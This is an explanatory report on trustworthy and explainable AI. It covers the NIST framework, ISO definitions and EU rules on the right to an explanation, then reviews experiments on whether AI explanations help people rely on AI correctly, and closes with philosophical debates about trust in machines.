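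In the United States, the main document is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system does its intended job and keeps doing it ("valid and reliable"), is safe, and can resist attacks and recover from them ("secure and resilient"). It is also "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable", protects privacy, and treats people fairly, which includes managing harmful bias. A diagram in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that explains the list, puts "valid and reliable" at the base because the other characteristics are worth little in a system that doesn't work. The diagram shows "accountable and transparent" alongside all the others.

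NIST takes several definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 specification by two international standards bodies. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A robust system maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances. The X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" might have been reliable at one hospital, but it wasn't robust.

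The same specification defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. This definition is weak because expectations can be low. If passengers expect a bus company's chatbot to get one timetable in five wrong, a chatbot that does so can meet their expectations. The word "verifiable" is more useful, since it rules out systems that nobody can test. Under another standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. The phrases "missed payment" and "low income" could meet this definition if those were the important factors, although they fail Markus and colleagues' stricter one.

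| Document | Force | Place of transparency and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | Voluntary | Explicability is a principle, and explainability is part of the transparency requirement |
| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | Not legally binding | One principle covers both |
| NIST framework (2023) | Voluntary | Transparency goes with accountability, and explainability with interpretability |
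| ISO/IEC TS 5723 and 22989 (2022) | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them | Explainability is a property of the system |

NIST's list may change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In late 2026 NIST was still working on the revision, and version 1.0 remained current. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces an April 2026 concept note for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

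### NIST's "what", "how" and "why"

NIST distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability, but expects each to support the others. Transparency is about what happened in a system, explainability is about how the system made a decision, and interpretability is about why it made that decision and what the decision means for the user.

For the applicant with an income of $20,000 and one missed payment, the bank might answer "what" by disclosing that its scoring model processed the application on 4 May and that a loan officer followed the result. It would answer "how" by saying that the model adds up weighted facts and turns the total into a probability. It would answer "why" by telling the applicant that the missed payment cut the probability of approval from 65% to 29%.

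This distinction is clear enough within NIST's framework, but *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reverses "how" and "why". NIST also uses "interpretable" much more loosely than Rudin does, since it suggests that a provider can often address a lack of interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction.

NIST had set a higher standard for explanations in an earlier report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

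- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The third principle requires explanations to be faithful. This is separate from whether the decision is accurate, since a system can be right for reasons it misreports, or accurately report a bad reason. The bank that blamed a missed payment instead of the postcode might satisfy the first two principles, but not the third. The fourth principle resembles the part of DARPA's definition about showing users where a system performs badly, but it is stricter because the system has to hold back in those conditions, not just warn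 people.

The 2023 framework mentions the four principles only as further reading. Its section on explainability does not require a description of why a system made a prediction to be true. In the section on transparency, NIST claims that transparency "increases confidence in the AI system" by promoting understanding, which is a version of the claim that explanation produces trust. NIST cites no evidence for this there, but notes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, in which case more confidence would be a mistake.

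### When the requirements conflict

Suppose a hospital trains a system on past patients to decide who should see a kidney specialist first, and the system explains each decision by describing the most similar past patient. A woman who has to wait learns that a 34-year-old beekeeper from a nearby village had the same test results and recovered without treatment. The explanation is good, but it also reveals the medical history of someone she may know. The hospital can protect the beekeeper by removing the job and the village, but "a woman in her thirties" gives the new patient much less to compare herself with.

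The hospital might also protect its records by adding small random numbers to its statistics before training. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients with a common condition recovered without treatment, and 7 of 10 with a rare one. Both rates are 70%. Adding 2 to each number of recoveries raises the first rate to 70.2% and the second to 90%. The system would then recommend waiting far too often for people with the rare condition. NIST warns more generally that protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and so affect fairness.

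Explanation can conflict with accuracy too. If a short list of rules ranks 900 of 1,000 patients correctly and a neural network ranks 930, choosing the rules means 30 more mistakes. Rudin's results suggest that the gap is often close to zero for data in tables, so the hospital should measure the gap before giving up a model that its doctors can read. NIST says only that organisations "might face" this trade-off.

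None of the documents specifies how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. NIST says that analysis can show whether there is a trade-off and how large it is, but that the choice depends on the values at stake. It says organisations should make that choice openly and be able to justify it. The EU expert group asked developers to reason about trade-offs explicitly and document them, and said that a system should not go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

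NIST also says that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is hard to reconcile with trading one characteristic for another. If this were literally true, the 30 extra patients could never make up for even a slight loss of interpretability. A sensible reading is that organisations can make trade-offs as long as each characteristic meets a minimum. But the framework sets no minimums, so two hospitals could make opposite choices about the kidney system and both claim to follow the framework.

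### What EU law requires from suppliers

Most regulators have issued guidelines and recommendations for AI, but the EU chose binding rules, as Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The regulation, better known as the AI Act, aims to promote trustworthy AI but doesn't define the term. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are of two kinds. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

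The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. If a bank buys scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and anything known to affect its performance. When appropriate, they must also state how well it works for particular groups of people.

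Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so it doesn't ban opaque models. A supplier of a neural network could probably comply by providing good documentation and a method for interpreting the scores. The bank's customers also get nothing directly from this article, because the instructions go to the bank.

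### What people can ask for

EU law gives people affected by a decision two rights to an explanation. The older one is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. For years it was unclear how much information people had to be given.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a company must do to explain an automated credit assessment. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The customer's credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not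 explaining the assessment. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It might be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Just handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't a concise or intelligible explanation.

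The ruling is close to what several researchers had recommended. "Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" requires it to suit its audience. A bank couldn't satisfy the Court by publishing only its scoring formula, but it could largely do so by telling the applicant that they would have got the loan without the missed payment. A true counterfactual may still not be enough, because it can leave out data that affected the decision. In Martens and colleagues' example, the bank hid from a woman that she would have got the loan as a man, so it would have failed to say which of her data it used.

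Companies can't refuse to give an explanation simply by calling the information a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet thinks an explanation would reveal its secrets or other people's data, it has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides what the customer may see. National laws can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. This is a workable way to settle conflicts between explanation and privacy because the company doesn't make the decision.

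The GDPR right mainly covers decisions that software makes without real human involvement. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (2023), the Court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But if a loan officer looks at the score, the payslips and a letter from the employer before making up their own mind, the right may not cover the applicant.

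As currently worded, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded, other laws can restrict the right, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

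The Commission left this right out of its original proposal because it expected testing before release and risk management to be sufficient. According to a contribution on AlgoSoc, Article 86 may add little if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but it can still be useful. Its main addition is that it covers the loan officer's decision. Its main weakness is that the bank has to explain the system's role in the decision but not why the system produced its score. The officer could truthfully answer that the score was 29%, that the bank normally refuses below 50%, and that nothing in the file justified an exception. To explain why the score was 29%, the bank would need information from the software company, which Article 13 addresses.

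### From when do these rights apply?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for the products in Annex I start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The official reason is that the technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were behind schedule.

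The amendment did not change Article 86, which still takes effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the right to an explanation applies to decisions based on high-risk systems, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among those postponed. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems until December 2027, and so nothing to explain under Article 86 before then.

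It could also cite Article 111, which the amendment reworded. High-risk systems on the market before the postponed date, December 2027, fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date. This applies to every system in use today, so on a literal reading nobody can use Article 86 against a private company before then. A court might read the text more generously, but someone refused a loan in 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR if they can. Austria's social affairs ministry already has a consumer manual on the Article 86 right, Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), but readers may have to wait more than two years to use that right.

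The exemption for older systems could last much longer than the delay. It covers a type and model rather than individual copies, so a company that launches its scoring software in November 2027 can keep selling new copies for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Systems for private banks have no such deadline, which gives suppliers a reason to leave old models unchanged.

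Other duties only require someone to tell people that AI is involved. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under a provision reproduced by activeMind.legal, deployers will later have to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. These notices don't explain decisions, but people who don't know that a system scored them are unlikely to ask for an explanation. According to the Act's preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, deployers should also tell people about their right to an explanation.

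| What a person is owed in the EU | By whom | From when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | The company or body responsible for processing the data | May 2018 |
| Notice that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | The provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Notice that an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them | The deployer | 2 December 2027 |
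| Notice before a high-risk system comes into use at work | The employer | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

### A label or a set of duties?

Critics of these lists complain that they let companies declare their own products trustworthy. One critic came from inside the EU expert group. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger called its guidelines "ethics washing" in 2019 and objected that the final text had dropped the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, which Metzinger had helped to draft. (Metzinger also thought that machines can't be trustworthy at all, which is a separate objection.)

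A good deal supports the complaint. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) notes that the guidelines' assessment list is mainly for developers and deployers, who would be checking themselves. NIST's framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark. Even under the AI Act, biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessor before going on sale, so a company that sells software for hiring or credit scoring will assess its own compliance.

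Defenders reply that a list turns a vague ideal into duties that somebody can check. This is true of some duties. Suppose a supplier's instructions state an accuracy of 92%, a figure the supplier might not have given without Article 13, and a hospital tries the system on 200 of its own patients. It should get about 184 right. If it gets only 170 right, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a system that was really 92% accurate would do that badly less than once in a thousand trials. More likely, either the figure is wrong or the hospital's patients differ from those in the supplier's tests, and the hospital can demand to know which.

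No comparable test exists for "clear and meaningful", or for fairness when people disagree about what is fair. Standards could make such terms more precise, but they are late, so for these vaguer requirements the defenders are describing what the lists may become. NIST is still drafting too. It asked for comments on the method for evaluating AI systems in its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), it also asked for comments on templates for public documentation, which it hopes to turn into a standard.

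The defenders have a stronger case where an outsider has the power to check. The EU's amendment lets its AI Office inspect the systems it supervises, order companies to explain them and impose fines. The Austrian ruling shows that courts can enforce a duty as loosely worded as "meaningful information", though this can take a lot of effort. In a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month, the customer complained to a data protection authority, won in one court, had to go to another to get the judgment enforced, and then waited for a ruling from Luxembourg.

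## Do explanations lead people to trust AI when they should?

In most experiments, explanations make people more willing to accept an AI's advice, including when the advice is wrong. Explanations help people rely on AI correctly mainly when they make its answers easy to check. A court can order a company to explain a decision, but the explanation may not help anyone judge whether the decision was right.

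Relying on an AI correctly means accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. People can agree with an AI often without doing this, as in the example of the cashiers and the banknote program. An explanation can raise both trust and agreement while making people's decisions worse.

### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a customs officer has to decide whether each of 100 parcels contains banned goods. An AI answers yes or no for each parcel and gets 80 right.

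| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers the officer accepts (out of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong answers the officer accepts (out of 20) | 6 | 16 |
| Times the officer agrees with the AI | 70 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 76 |

Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer always gives the right one, so the officer makes 64 + 14 = 78 correct decisions without explanations and 72 + 4 = 76 with them. Accepting every AI answer without reading it would give 80. With explanations, the officer agrees with the AI on 18 more parcels but follows 80% of its mistakes instead of 30%.

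The same change in behaviour would look like a success if the AI were more accurate. If the AI judged 95 of the 100 parcels correctly, and the officer accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, explanations would raise the average score from 79.5 to 86.5. At those rates, explanations raise the score whenever the AI is right more than about 83% of the time. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore find that explanations improve decisions even if they only persuade people to accept more of its answers, right or wrong. With explanations, the officer would accept four of the AI's five mistakes instead of one or two, which could matter more than the average score if one of those parcels held explosives.

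### Explanations and reported trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper, where moderate correlations start at 0.3. Explainability statistically accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

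The results also varied between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their figures imply that the correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about zero to 0.37.

It is hard to say what this average represents, because the studies covered different topics, including data governance, algorithmic bias and interface design. Sixty measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, which don't normally produce a correlation.

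A correlation also can't show that explanations caused the trust. People who like a system may rate both its explanations and their trust in it highly, and some questionnaires include understanding in their measure of trust. Even if explanations did cause the trust, the pooled figure doesn't separate trust in good systems from trust in bad ones.

People may also trust a system for reasons that have little to do with its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents tried a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation did little to sway them. They trusted the tool largely because researchers, rather than a company, had made it.

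More information can even reduce trust. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 people on an online course who graded their own essays and then received grades from other learners. An algorithm adjusted these grades to allow for harsh or inaccurate graders. Some learners saw only their final grade, some also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and others saw the explanation along with each individual grade and how it had changed. They then answered questions that measured their trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

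| What learners saw | Trust if the grade was lower than expected | Trust if it was about as expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Kizilcec concludes that the explanation restored disappointed learners' trust and that the extra data reduced it again. But the gap between disappointed and satisfied learners closed partly because satisfied learners who read the explanation reported less trust on average than those who didn't. Kizilcec found no significant effect among satisfied learners, but with 103 people in six groups, a fairly large effect could go undetected.

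The experiment doesn't show which learners trusted the system the right amount. If the individual grades for an essay varied widely, learners who saw them had a good reason to trust the final grade less, and a designer who hid the grades to protect trust would keep that reason from them.

### Do people make better decisions?

Experiments that score people's decisions can answer this better, but many used an AI that was far more accurate than the participants. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had seemed to help. In nearly all of them, people would have scored even higher by accepting every answer the AI gave. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87% alone. Explanations that only persuaded people to accept the AI's answers would have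 raised their scores, as they would for the customs officer with a very accurate AI.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. One version showed the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others added an explanation, such as highlighting the words that most influenced the answer.

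On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

Although these totals are similar, explaining the AI's answer had two opposite effects on the beer reviews and logic questions. It made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews without help, and the researchers think this may have taught participants to be wary of it.

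The researchers tried to improve the explanations by having a person write or select them, but accuracy didn't rise significantly. They also had the AI give reasons for another answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended, but they still had to work out the answer themselves, and their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Showing people how a model works can also make them less likely to correct its mistakes. In their experiments on New York apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Their model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued the apartment much too highly. People who could see that figure corrected the model's estimate less than people who couldn't see how the model worked. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment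 with prices typical of the whole United States.

The researchers suspect participants had so much to read that they overlooked the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. A short warning about an unusual case may be more useful than a full view of the model.

For ordinary apartments, people followed a simple model whose workings they could see no more closely than a complicated one whose workings were hidden. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the simple model, by a quarter of a point out of five, so measuring confidence alone would have suggested that transparency increased trust.

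Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations of the AI's answers nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to these results.

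This doesn't prove that explanations never help. The analysis compares experiments that differed in many other ways, and their results varied widely (I² = 97.7%). Explanations might help on some tasks and harm on others, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect such patterns. But a company can't reasonably assume that adding explanations will improve its staff's decisions.

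It mattered much more whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
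| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, training customs officers to recognise banned goods may improve their use of an AI more than rewriting its explanations would.

### Making people think first

An explanation can help people notice an AI's mistake only if they read it carefully. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely study each explanation, because this takes effort. Instead, they form a general view of the AI's competence, and simply being given explanations can make the AI seem more competent.

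The team tested ways to make people think harder. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In other versions, participants had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

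| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Versions that made people think | 27% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time when they had to think first and 56% when they saw everything immediately. These figures imply that thinking first lowered their accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the benefit.

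Every version with AI also included explanations, so the experiment can't show how much harm the explanations did. The drop from 49% to 8% might have been much the same if the AI had given suggestions without explanations.

Participants who said they trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong choice of ingredient, but no more likely to follow its right one. They also tended to prefer the versions in which they did worst when the AI was wrong. A company that chose between designs by asking users which they liked and trusted could easily pick a harmful one.

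The gains were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, making people think raised the share who chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. A hospital that made its staff decide before seeing the AI's advice might mostly help those who already enjoy mental effort.

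Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found some evidence that deciding first helps. In their third experiment, people estimated all the apartment prices before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw the model's workings corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. They may have noticed the extra bathrooms because they had looked at the apartment before seeing the model.

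### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice to save effort. People can accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. In many earlier experiments, checking took about as much work as doing the task, so the explanation gave people little reason to check.

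Five studies tested this with 731 people, using mazes and a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI named the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was a line drawn through the maze to the exit the AI had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people accepted wrong answers less often when they were shown the line. Solving a maze of that size takes a long time, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker.

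Whether the explanation reduced overreliance depended on its format. When the researchers described the same path in words, as a list of left, right, up and down turns, they found no reduction in overreliance compared with giving no explanation. The words contained the same information as the line, but readers had to trace the route themselves. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but with so few people, the true rate could be above zero.

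People also overrelied less on the AI when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking a 50-cent maze is worth up to 10 cents on average, while checking a one-cent maze is worth at most a fifth of a cent. Participants in a badly paid experiment may therefore accept wrong answers that they would check at work. Employees whose managers reward speed may also accept wrong answers for the same reason.

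These results suggest that designers should make checking an answer much easier than finding it. A mathematical proof can do this, and so can a quotation with a link to the right page. This is harder to do for predictions. A loan officer can check that an applicant missed a payment, but that doesn't show whether the applicant will default.

The mazes were also a favourable test because the drawn path always exposed the AI's mistakes. A real system's explanation might not reflect how the system reached its answer, and checking it would then give the user false confidence.

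### Explanations from language models

Most of this research used fairly simple AI. Ma's survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024, written in 2022), found little work on how non-experts respond to explanations of complex models. Chatbots make this gap more important because they usually give reasons without being asked, whether or not those reasons reflect how they reached their answers.

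In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

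People also relied less on a wrong answer if the explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, so this result is based on very few questions. Explanations and sources both made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might have revealed a mistake.

Sources probably helped because they let people check the answer. They don't help people who never open them, and Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study of AI search in which participants rarely clicked the links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly.

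Even good links to evidence may not change how much people rely on an AI's answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that connects each claim in a language model's answer about academic papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants in its study trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, by 0.44 standard deviations, but their reliance on its answers didn't change significantly. Some were short of time and edited the answers very little, so the links may have given them good reasons for doubt but they had too little time to act on them.

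Sometimes users can't check the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this situation by giving high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

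| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The figures for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns because half the answers were wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results don't fully support this, because seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two, and led to as many correct judgements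 as the two-sided arguments did.

The study also defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that measure, people who saw no explanation did worst, at 47%, and people who saw arguments for both sides did best, at 41%. The groups were small, so chance could explain the difference in how many wrong answers these two groups accepted. Two-sided arguments are still promising when accepting a wrong answer would be especially harmful, since people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

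Even the best explanations in the experiment raised the share of correct judgements to only 60%, when guessing would have produced 50%. Most chatbot companies show users a summary of the model's reasoning, which barely helped in this experiment. DeepSeek R1 is now an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make their remaining mistakes easier to recognise.

Another approach is for the model to say how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, wording that expresses uncertainty can change how much people rely on an answer. Tone may also mislead people, so *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varies both whether a model's reasoning is correct and how confident it sounds, to find out which one people respond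 to.

Expressions of doubt help only if they appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and says it is unsure about 20, including eight of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 20 can catch eight mistakes. If the chatbot expressed doubt at random, checking 20 answers would catch about two. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Xiong and colleagues in which language models that stated their confidence were often overconfident, particularly on tasks that needed specialist knowledge. Users are least able to notice mistakes on those tasks.

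## Can an AI system deserve trust without being explainable?

When people can't tell which of an AI's answers are wrong, they need some other reason to trust it. A long record of right answers may be reason enough, even if nobody can explain how the system works. Philosophers disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by trust. For the kinds of trust that make sense for a machine, a good record often is enough. But a record is evidence only about conditions like those it covers, and an explanation can help people notice when conditions have changed.

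### Trust as a moral relationship

People feel betrayed when a friend reveals their secret, but not when a lamp stops working. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) uses examples like these to introduce a common view among philosophers, that trust is reliance plus some "extra factor". It discusses three accounts of trust that the philosopher Mark Ryan set out in 2020. On the affective account, people trust a friend with a secret because they think the friend cares about them. On the normative account, they trust the friend because they think the friend ought to keep the secret and would be to blame for revealing it. On the rational account, they only estimate how likely the friend is to keep it.

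An AI has no feelings and can't take the blame, so Ryan concludes that nobody can trust it in the affective or normative sense. The rational sense applies to machines, but Ryan sees it as little more than reliance and would replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Thomas Metzinger, the critic inside the EU's expert group, went further and called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", as Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) report in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. On this view, calling a chatbot untrustworthy is as mistaken as calling it trustworthy, because neither word applies to an AI.

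If Ryan and Metzinger are right, explanations can't make an AI trustworthy, because explaining how a network reached its output doesn't give the network goodwill. It would still matter whether people can sensibly rely on a system they don't understand. Koskinen (2024), in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, worries that scientists can't. Scientists constantly depend on work they haven't checked, but it comes from colleagues who can take responsibility for it. An opaque AI can't take responsibility, so Koskinen calls scientists' reliance on it "blind".

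Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that developers can be responsible for how an opaque system processes information. Peters adds that some uncertainty is inevitable even in science done entirely by people, because any general conclusion from observations might be wrong. Peters defends doing without full transparency but not without explanations, and thinks explainable AI can supply public reasons for accepting an output.

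Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, also considers trust a moral relationship, but argues that it requires transparency. Suppose an investor committed to fighting climate change gives money to a broker, who knows about this commitment but earns a good return by investing in coal power plants. The investor may reasonably feel betrayed, so it matters how and why the broker makes money as well as how much. Von Eschenbach applies the same standard to Deep Patient, a neural network that learned from the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted illnesses such as diabetes and schizophrenia better than simpler methods did, but the researchers couldn't say how. Von Eschenbach would call such a system reliable but not trustworthy.

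The broker example doesn't show that trust in AI needs explanations. The investor could find out about the coal from a list of investments, without learning how the broker reasoned. Similarly, an auditor can test whether a loan program treats men and women with identical records differently, even if nobody can explain its scores. A list of the symptoms behind one of Deep Patient's predictions wouldn't show that the network cared about the patient's interests, since it has no motives.

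Von Eschenbach accepts that most people couldn't follow a technical explanation, and suggests that they place their trust in the wider system of people and machines. For example, a patient trusts the doctor, who trusts a technician, who understands the explanation. So only the technician needs an explanation, and it isn't clear why the technician couldn't rely on good test results instead.

Zanotti and colleagues defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" by proposing a separate kind of trust for machines. Like trust between people, it requires reliability and something more, and it matters when someone is vulnerable and can't be sure what will happen. The additional requirement might be goodwill between people, while for AI it includes fairness, transparency and respect for people's ability to make their own choices.

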